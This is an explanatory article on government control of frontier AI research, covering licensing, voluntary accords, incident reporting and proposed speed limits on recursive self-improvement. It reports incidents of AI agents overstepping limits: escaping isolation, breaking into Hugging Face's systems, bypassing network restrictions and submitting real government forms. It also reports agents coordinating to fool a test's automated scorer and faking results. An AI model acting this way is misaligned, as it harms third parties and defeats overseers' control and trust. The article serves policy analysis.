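# Government control of AI research, and how states and companies could coordinate it

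## What government control of AI research means

Government control of AI research means that public authorities set the direction and limits of AI development, and companies work within them. In its mildest form, officials and companies agree on safety practices that no court can enforce. Stricter forms include permits, reporting duties and caps on computing power. In the strictest forms, a state owns the laboratories, or many states together ban a kind of research everywhere. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies and laboratories that train them.

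### From research to release

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the machines and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Much of the research happens at small scale, where a team can cheaply test a change to the data or the algorithm before using it in a large training run.

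The next stage is training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on a vast body of data. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a current run can last three months or more. Developers measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The developer then tests the result, often in a sandbox (a computer environment sealed off from the outside), and its own staff start to use it. This use by staff is called internal deployment, and it can begin well before the public sees anything. Finally, the developer releases the model, either as a service that runs on the developer's machines or as an open-weight model,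 whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter.

A government can act at each of these stages, though not equally well. It can pay for research or demand reports on it, but it can hardly forbid an experiment that looks like ordinary programming. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, so many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can improve the same model repeatedly after the main run, and a permit for that run alone would not cover those improvements. At the testing stage, a government can require secure sandboxes and outside assessors.

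The newest target of government control is internal deployment. Lorica (2026), a self-declared sceptic of new rules, surveys the proposals in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. He finds it practical, at least in principle, to make developers evaluate an internal model before it helps to build its successor, though he asks who would decide what counts as passing. He is less convinced by proposals that a model should spend three to nine months in public use before it may do internal research, because public use, he argues, may not reveal what happens when a model gets access to a laboratory's training systems.

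In 2026, the US government intervened at the release stage. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns that it did not define, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These controls determined who could use a finished model, but did not address what either company might train next or how it might use its models to do so. Control of research has to cover those earlier stages, where there is no customer and often no public record.

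### Direction and limits

Governments also steer research without forbidding any of it, by funding some lines of work, announcing national goals and buying technology. When Anthropic refused to let its technology serve domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described OpenAI and Google as reportedly in talks to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The government used its purchasing to push the industry towards certain uses, without limiting what anyone could build.

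A limit, such as a permit, a cap on training compute or a ban, restricts what a developer may do but doesn't direct its work within those bounds. Limits and state direction can have opposing effects. A state that caps training runs while paying for faster military AI could speed up or slow down development overall. People who want the state to win a race and people who want it to call one off both use the phrase "government control", so it helps to ask which kind of control they mean.

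### Who decides, who works, who owns

Three questions separate the main proposals: who sets the limits, who does the research, and who owns the results.

| Regime | Who sets the limits | Who does the research | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Companies, by agreement with one another or with a government | Companies | Companies |
| Licensing | A public authority, which must give permission before an activity begins | Companies that hold a licence | Companies, on the licence's terms |
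| Prohibition | Lawmakers, for everyone | Nobody, within the banned field; companies outside it | Companies, for whatever stays lawful |
| State ownership | The government, as owner | A state laboratory or nationalized companies | The state |
| International agreement | Several states jointly | Companies or state laboratories, as the agreement provides | Companies, states or a joint body, as the agreement provides |

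The last row differs in kind from the others because an international agreement is defined by how many governments it binds, and its content can vary. States could agree on common licensing or on a ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls such a ban a Halt and defines it as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has good reason to believe that it can resume without catastrophic risk.

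State ownership determines who owns the results of AI research, but not how fast the research proceeds. A government that took over its laboratories might slow them down, or might increase their funding to beat a rival. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, weighs both outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most mental work. The essay argues that fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for a reckless or malicious one, but that government involvement could also replace competition between companies with more hostile competition between states and concentrate dangerous power in a few hands. It does not conclude which effect is larger.

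Real arrangements also don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. Soft nationalization is the usual name for growing government control over private AI companies without a change of owner. In a scenario from the same essay, it begins when two officials visit each leading laboratory and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress, while everyone present knows that export law could make the request compulsory. Such a laboratory would formally belong in the table's top row, but the government would already have a say in it without a vote. The scenario is speculation by a writer who disclaims expertise in law or government, but the American restrictions of 2026 show how far an administration can go with powers it already holds.

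### Recursive self-improvement

Until recently, rules that applied when a model was released seemed to cover most of what mattered, because a model could have little effect on the world before it had users. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, undercuts that assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at such activities could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

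Some writers define the newer term, recursive self-improvement, more strictly than others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts any case in which AI improves AI, even if the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's June 2026 account reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible if he meant partial self-improvement, in which humans still take part. A law would have to specify which kind it covers, because banning the partial kind would outlaw what developers do every day, and banning only the full kind would not yet forbid anything Anthropic says it does.

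Partial automation of AI research has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the training code of a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents worked on the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week.

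This evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, and the company acknowledges its limits. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality. People chose the safety problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

Would such help make progress run away? Chan and colleagues, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics, describe a loop. Better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems. Against the loop stands the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Economists compare the two forces with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort: roughly, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.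 Once AI does all the research, the cases are:

- *r* < 1: each round of improvement yields less than the last, and progress fades.
- *r* = 1: the forces cancel, and progress continues at a steady rate.
- *r* > 1: progress accelerates for as long as the condition holds.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

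The conclusion depends heavily on the second "if". Experiments need chips as well as researchers. If they need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle whether they do. Long training runs may also slow progress. Chan and colleagues claim only that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, not that they have reached it.

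Using AI to speed up research is awkward to regulate because it happens inside the company, perhaps months before the model is released. A developer might also keep its best research model off the market altogether. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify what a company must report. They want companies to report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, to governments and outside auditors.

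### The events of 2026

An accident at OpenAI in July gave the argument a concrete example. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents, which act on computers over many steps. Each was supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but they got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July.

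OpenAI let in outside investigators, two from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and because some activity was missing from their dataset.

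The damage was small, but the case matters for government control because a rule that took effect at release would not have covered the model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this was an internal research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part, but without the safeguards its customers get. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs as early as late May, when an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced odd network activity to a test and advised that it need not stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what the agents were doing. This supports a duty to report such events, but it also suggests that an outside regulator with less access than OpenAI's own staff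 could easily have missed them.

Developers other than OpenAI have had such trouble too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total was 1,224 a day later, when the blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories ask the US government to support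 joint work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions needed to pace automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They are turning to government because, they say, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories were a small part of the workforce. One count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. But senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger. The mild wording probably helps explain why so many people signed.

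The companies had started asking for controls before the attack. On 4 June Anthropic said the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, Scientific American reported, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had joined it in calling for an international watchdog. After the attack, when OpenAI had already paused some of its own training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called on governments to require outside evaluators inside every frontier developer.

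Some lawmakers wanted the companies to act first. The employees had asked government for the means to slow down together. Less than six weeks later, in a letter of early September that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once.

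## The case for voluntary agreements without licensing

The Trump administration wants to know what frontier developers are building without requiring them to get its permission. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's new AI task force, described the aim in an October interview: at each step, "the government is informed, but we're also not holding people back" (MeriTalk, 2026). This position rules out licensing but leaves room for testing, promises and perhaps a duty to report accidents.

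### Grounds for leaving companies in charge

The economic argument is that nobody can know in advance which AI designs and products will succeed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees the market as a process of discovery in which firms compete with different ideas and technologies, and constant turnover shows which ones work. If the government owned or directed the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and Thierer expects the market would stagnate. He also fears for free speech, citing the history of state control over communications technology.

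Thierer argues mainly against state ownership, including the equity stakes that, according to reports he cites, senior Trump officials had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument is weaker against licensing, because a regulator can refuse a dangerous training run without choosing which company wins, and Thierer himself accepts taxes and generally applicable regulations. The argument is somewhat stronger if a permit depends on an official's view of which technical approach is safe, since the regulator would then be choosing between designs.

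The administration also cites competition with China. Trump argues that Chinese firms could gain ground if American ones slowed down, and that federal law enforcement can handle people who misuse AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first would also put the country in a better position to deal with the risks.

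Distrust of central control extends beyond the usual opponents of regulation. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the administration's June order because it tried to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of mandatory licensing. But he worried that the administration might use even voluntary tests to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, feared that officials would press firms to change their products or terms of service to suit the president. Licensing would give an administration with such aims more power over companies.

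### Executive Order 14409

The order that Jain and Warner were discussing, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, shows how the administration would examine frontier models without licensing them. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together to strengthen the security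 of critical infrastructure.

Everything after the design of the test is optional for the developer. Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That clause does not bind Congress, and a later one preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The administration could therefore disclaim licensing and, in the same year, restrict who might use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

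Trump was due to sign an earlier, more demanding draft of the order on 21 May but postponed it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Between the previous night and that morning, he had spoken to Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

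CyberScoop found that the final version cut the period of government access from 90 days to "up to" 30. The final version also explicitly ruled out licensing and gave companies significant influence over which models the government would test. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. He said the order applies only to models with a marked jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version of an existing model.

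Accounts differ on how strict the draft was. The Next Web described its 90-day review as mandatory, whereas CyberScoop and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describe the review as voluntary in both versions. If CyberScoop and IAPP are right, the industry lobbied hard against a review that companies could have declined. The most likely explanation is that companies expected bad consequences if they refused. If so, a voluntary scheme can put more pressure on a developer than its wording implies.

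The order does little to control AI research. Because the test measures hacking ability, the order would not cover a model that was good at designing its successor but poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as whether a model follows human values, to security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so the framework would have set no date for officials to see it.

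### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September goes further, covering training as well as deployment. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists the six as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the accord to systems that exceed human ability.

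The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the one-page text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
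2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports of the internal and external assessors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also promise to meet to develop common standards, and they concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

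The scheme resembles the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But in American finance the law requires the audit and punishes false accounts, and the accord has no such backing. It sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments sends those reports to the government or defines a test result at which a company must stop training. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation.

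Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, in remarks carried by Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met representatives of the signatories, and the two sides agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. There is no penalty for missing these dates, but they make it possible to tell when a company is late.

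### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, which would move the deadline to about 12 February.

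Clayton, the chair, is a former Wall Street lawyer who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. He leads the force with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. It coordinates and advises from within the executive branch and is not an independent regulator.

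At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and similar incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, Stan wrote, citing Bloomberg.

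By then an accident at Anthropic had drawn the force's attention to incident reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton later cited the case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory.

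So far, the official guidance is voluntary. On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST's part came from a centre that appears to be CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, under a new name. The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get round its operator's controls, and the ninth is to notify the government.

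A legal duty to report would fit the administration's position better than it may seem to, because a company would have to tell officials what had happened but would still decide for itself what to build next. The government's handling of a cryptography problem suggests how this could work. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a joint statement of 2 December in which three federal cyber offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Officials assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The government learned of a serious matter without having licensed anyone, but outsiders cannot check the finding because the statement did not identify the affected systems.

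The administration also relies on prosecution. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Criminal law suits cases in which a person uses AI to break into a computer, but it suits the July attack less well because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Clayton says the developer is responsible in such cases for whatever its product does, but he has yet to say what that responsibility would mean in law.

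### What companies have done unasked

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies have stopped work when no law required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

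On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

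Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has delayed training by six weeks, and it waits 14 days before letting a new model work on its successors. Some would like the law to require a much longer wait, but Anthropic's applies to internal deployment, which the executive order does not cover. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

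Even so, every frontier developer among the signatories released or announced a new model within about seven weeks. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, the Hindustan Times reported, and 9to5Mac reported the release of xAI's Grok 4.6 two days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters. On 3 September, between its own pauses, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after the accord, and restricted access to it at first, Business Today reported.

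OpenAI shelved a flagship model despite the expense, which shows that commercial pressure does not always win. But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had already escaped their limits, and the company chose when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The pauses lasted weeks, so they do not show that a company would accept falling months behind a rival. They also took place while politicians were openly discussing regulation, and nobody can tell how much of the caution would remain without that prospect.

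### Whether reports and promises are enough

Critics doubt that the government would be as well informed as Clayton hopes. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that existing arrangements do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. The public learned of the recent cases only from independent researchers and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. GovAI's examples also suggest that some reporting laws would be inadequate. California has a reporting law, but officials there said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

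Slow reporting is another weakness. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes several delays. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such warnings. A legal deadline might have shortened OpenAI's delay, but it could not have made Anthropic report the false tip before noticing it.

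Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that a licence would not have supplied the missing knowledge either. OpenAI's own leaders did not understand what their agents were doing in early July, and an official who had approved the work beforehand would have known even less. Clayton wants talks between government and companies to be "candid and comprehensive", and a company has less reason to hide bad news from an official who cannot refuse it a permit. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a proposal from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations that could address the accord's lack of common standards. Clayton could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. The companies would then share one set of safety and security standards, though they would still write those standards themselves.

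Candour from companies is useful only if officials can act on it. If a company reported a dangerous training run and declined to stop it, the administration would have no licence to withdraw. It could try persuasion, or it could use its purchasing power and laws meant for other purposes, as it did with Anthropic in 2026. People who oppose licensing because they distrust central control have reason to dislike that second approach too, since a licensing law could at least set out in advance what a developer must do and on what grounds officials may refuse a licence.

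## The case for a regulator that licenses and slows companies

Dario Amodei wants a law that would let officials stop his own company, Anthropic, from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Private companies would still build frontier AI and keep the profits, but a public authority could delay them until their safety work caught up. The White House's voluntary arrangements do not give officials this power.

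The argument starts with competition, because a developer that stops to fix a problem loses ground to rivals, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A rule that binds every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same government. Amodei welcomes the White House accord but thinks that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek press.

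### Amodei's three steps

When Amodei first called for pacing, in September, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone effectively. Studying them for signs of future danger, he argued, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do go wrong in ways that researchers can study, so they could now make use of extra time. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

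His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.
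2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In November METR published its finding that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A regulator would need this kind of figure and could not easily get it from outside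 the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the commitment but says the laboratories are holding some things back, because even companies with no misconduct to hide have trade secrets.

The September plan left much to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not police itself, and that Amodei, whose company was by then winning the commercial race, was an odd person to entrust with setting its pace. Amodei partly answers this objection in a second essay, published on 30 November, where he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution and proposes legislation.

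### What the law would require

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Three concern what a developer must reveal and who may act on it.

A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. Sensitive details could go to independent evaluators or regulators instead. These rules would have caught the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But it is hard to write a rule that a reluctant company cannot satisfy with paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone knows how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could not game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework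 to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then examine the model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, says the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The testers would also try to breach the company's security around its model weights (the trained parameters) and algorithmic secrets. If a model presented an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its release, its internal use or its training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but thinks disputed judgment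 calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

Every frontier developer would also have to host embedded evaluators, who could be government staff or employees of licensed private organisations. A test assesses one model at one time, while an evaluator who works on site can also notice that engineers have switched off a monitor or that nobody follows the written procedure.

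A power to block is weaker than licensing, which requires the regulator's approval before work can start. With only a veto, work goes ahead unless the regulator objects, so a slow or understaffed regulator lets everything through. Anthropic's comparison with aviation points towards licensing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in June Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, which inspects aircraft before they may fly.

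The framework that Anthropic published with that June essay would apply the law to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with one based on capability, since dangerous models will probably take less computing power to train as methods improve.

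Hot Air argues that the compute threshold is too low. Today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations to train, and a sample bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25, about 1% of that. California and New York use 10^26. The objection is strong if compute is the only test. But the June framework also has revenue and spending conditions, so a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would still be exempt until it was very large.

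Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing tort liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, so a company that followed every safety rule could still be sued. Alongside these domestic rules, he wants tighter controls on China. InfoCom lists an end to shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on using data centres remotely from China, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Amodei expects these controls to preserve the American lead and so give American companies room to be careful.

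### The speed limit

The fourth element addresses recursive self-improvement. Amodei would keep partial self-improvement legal, but he thinks any company would be wrong to attempt full self-improvement, in which no human takes part. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

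If each generation of models must help build the next, a waiting period of W days allows at most 365/W generations a year, even if building them takes no time. That is about six generations at 60 days and four at 90. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow 26.

Building does take time, of course. If each generation takes B days to build once the previous one is available for research, the yearly maximum is 365/(B + W):

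| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 0 | no limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The first row is close to present practice, since a large training run can take three months. In that case, a 60-day wait cuts the number of generations by about 40%. If AI researchers brought the building time down to ten days, the same wait would cut it by 86%. So the rule slows developers least when progress is already slow, and most in the runaway case that worries Amodei. He compares the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from accelerating. A 14-day wait would be weak by this measure, because it would still permit a new generation every 24 days if each took ten days to build.

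The formula counts generations but doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. A developer allowed only four generations a year would have reason to make each improvement as large as possible.

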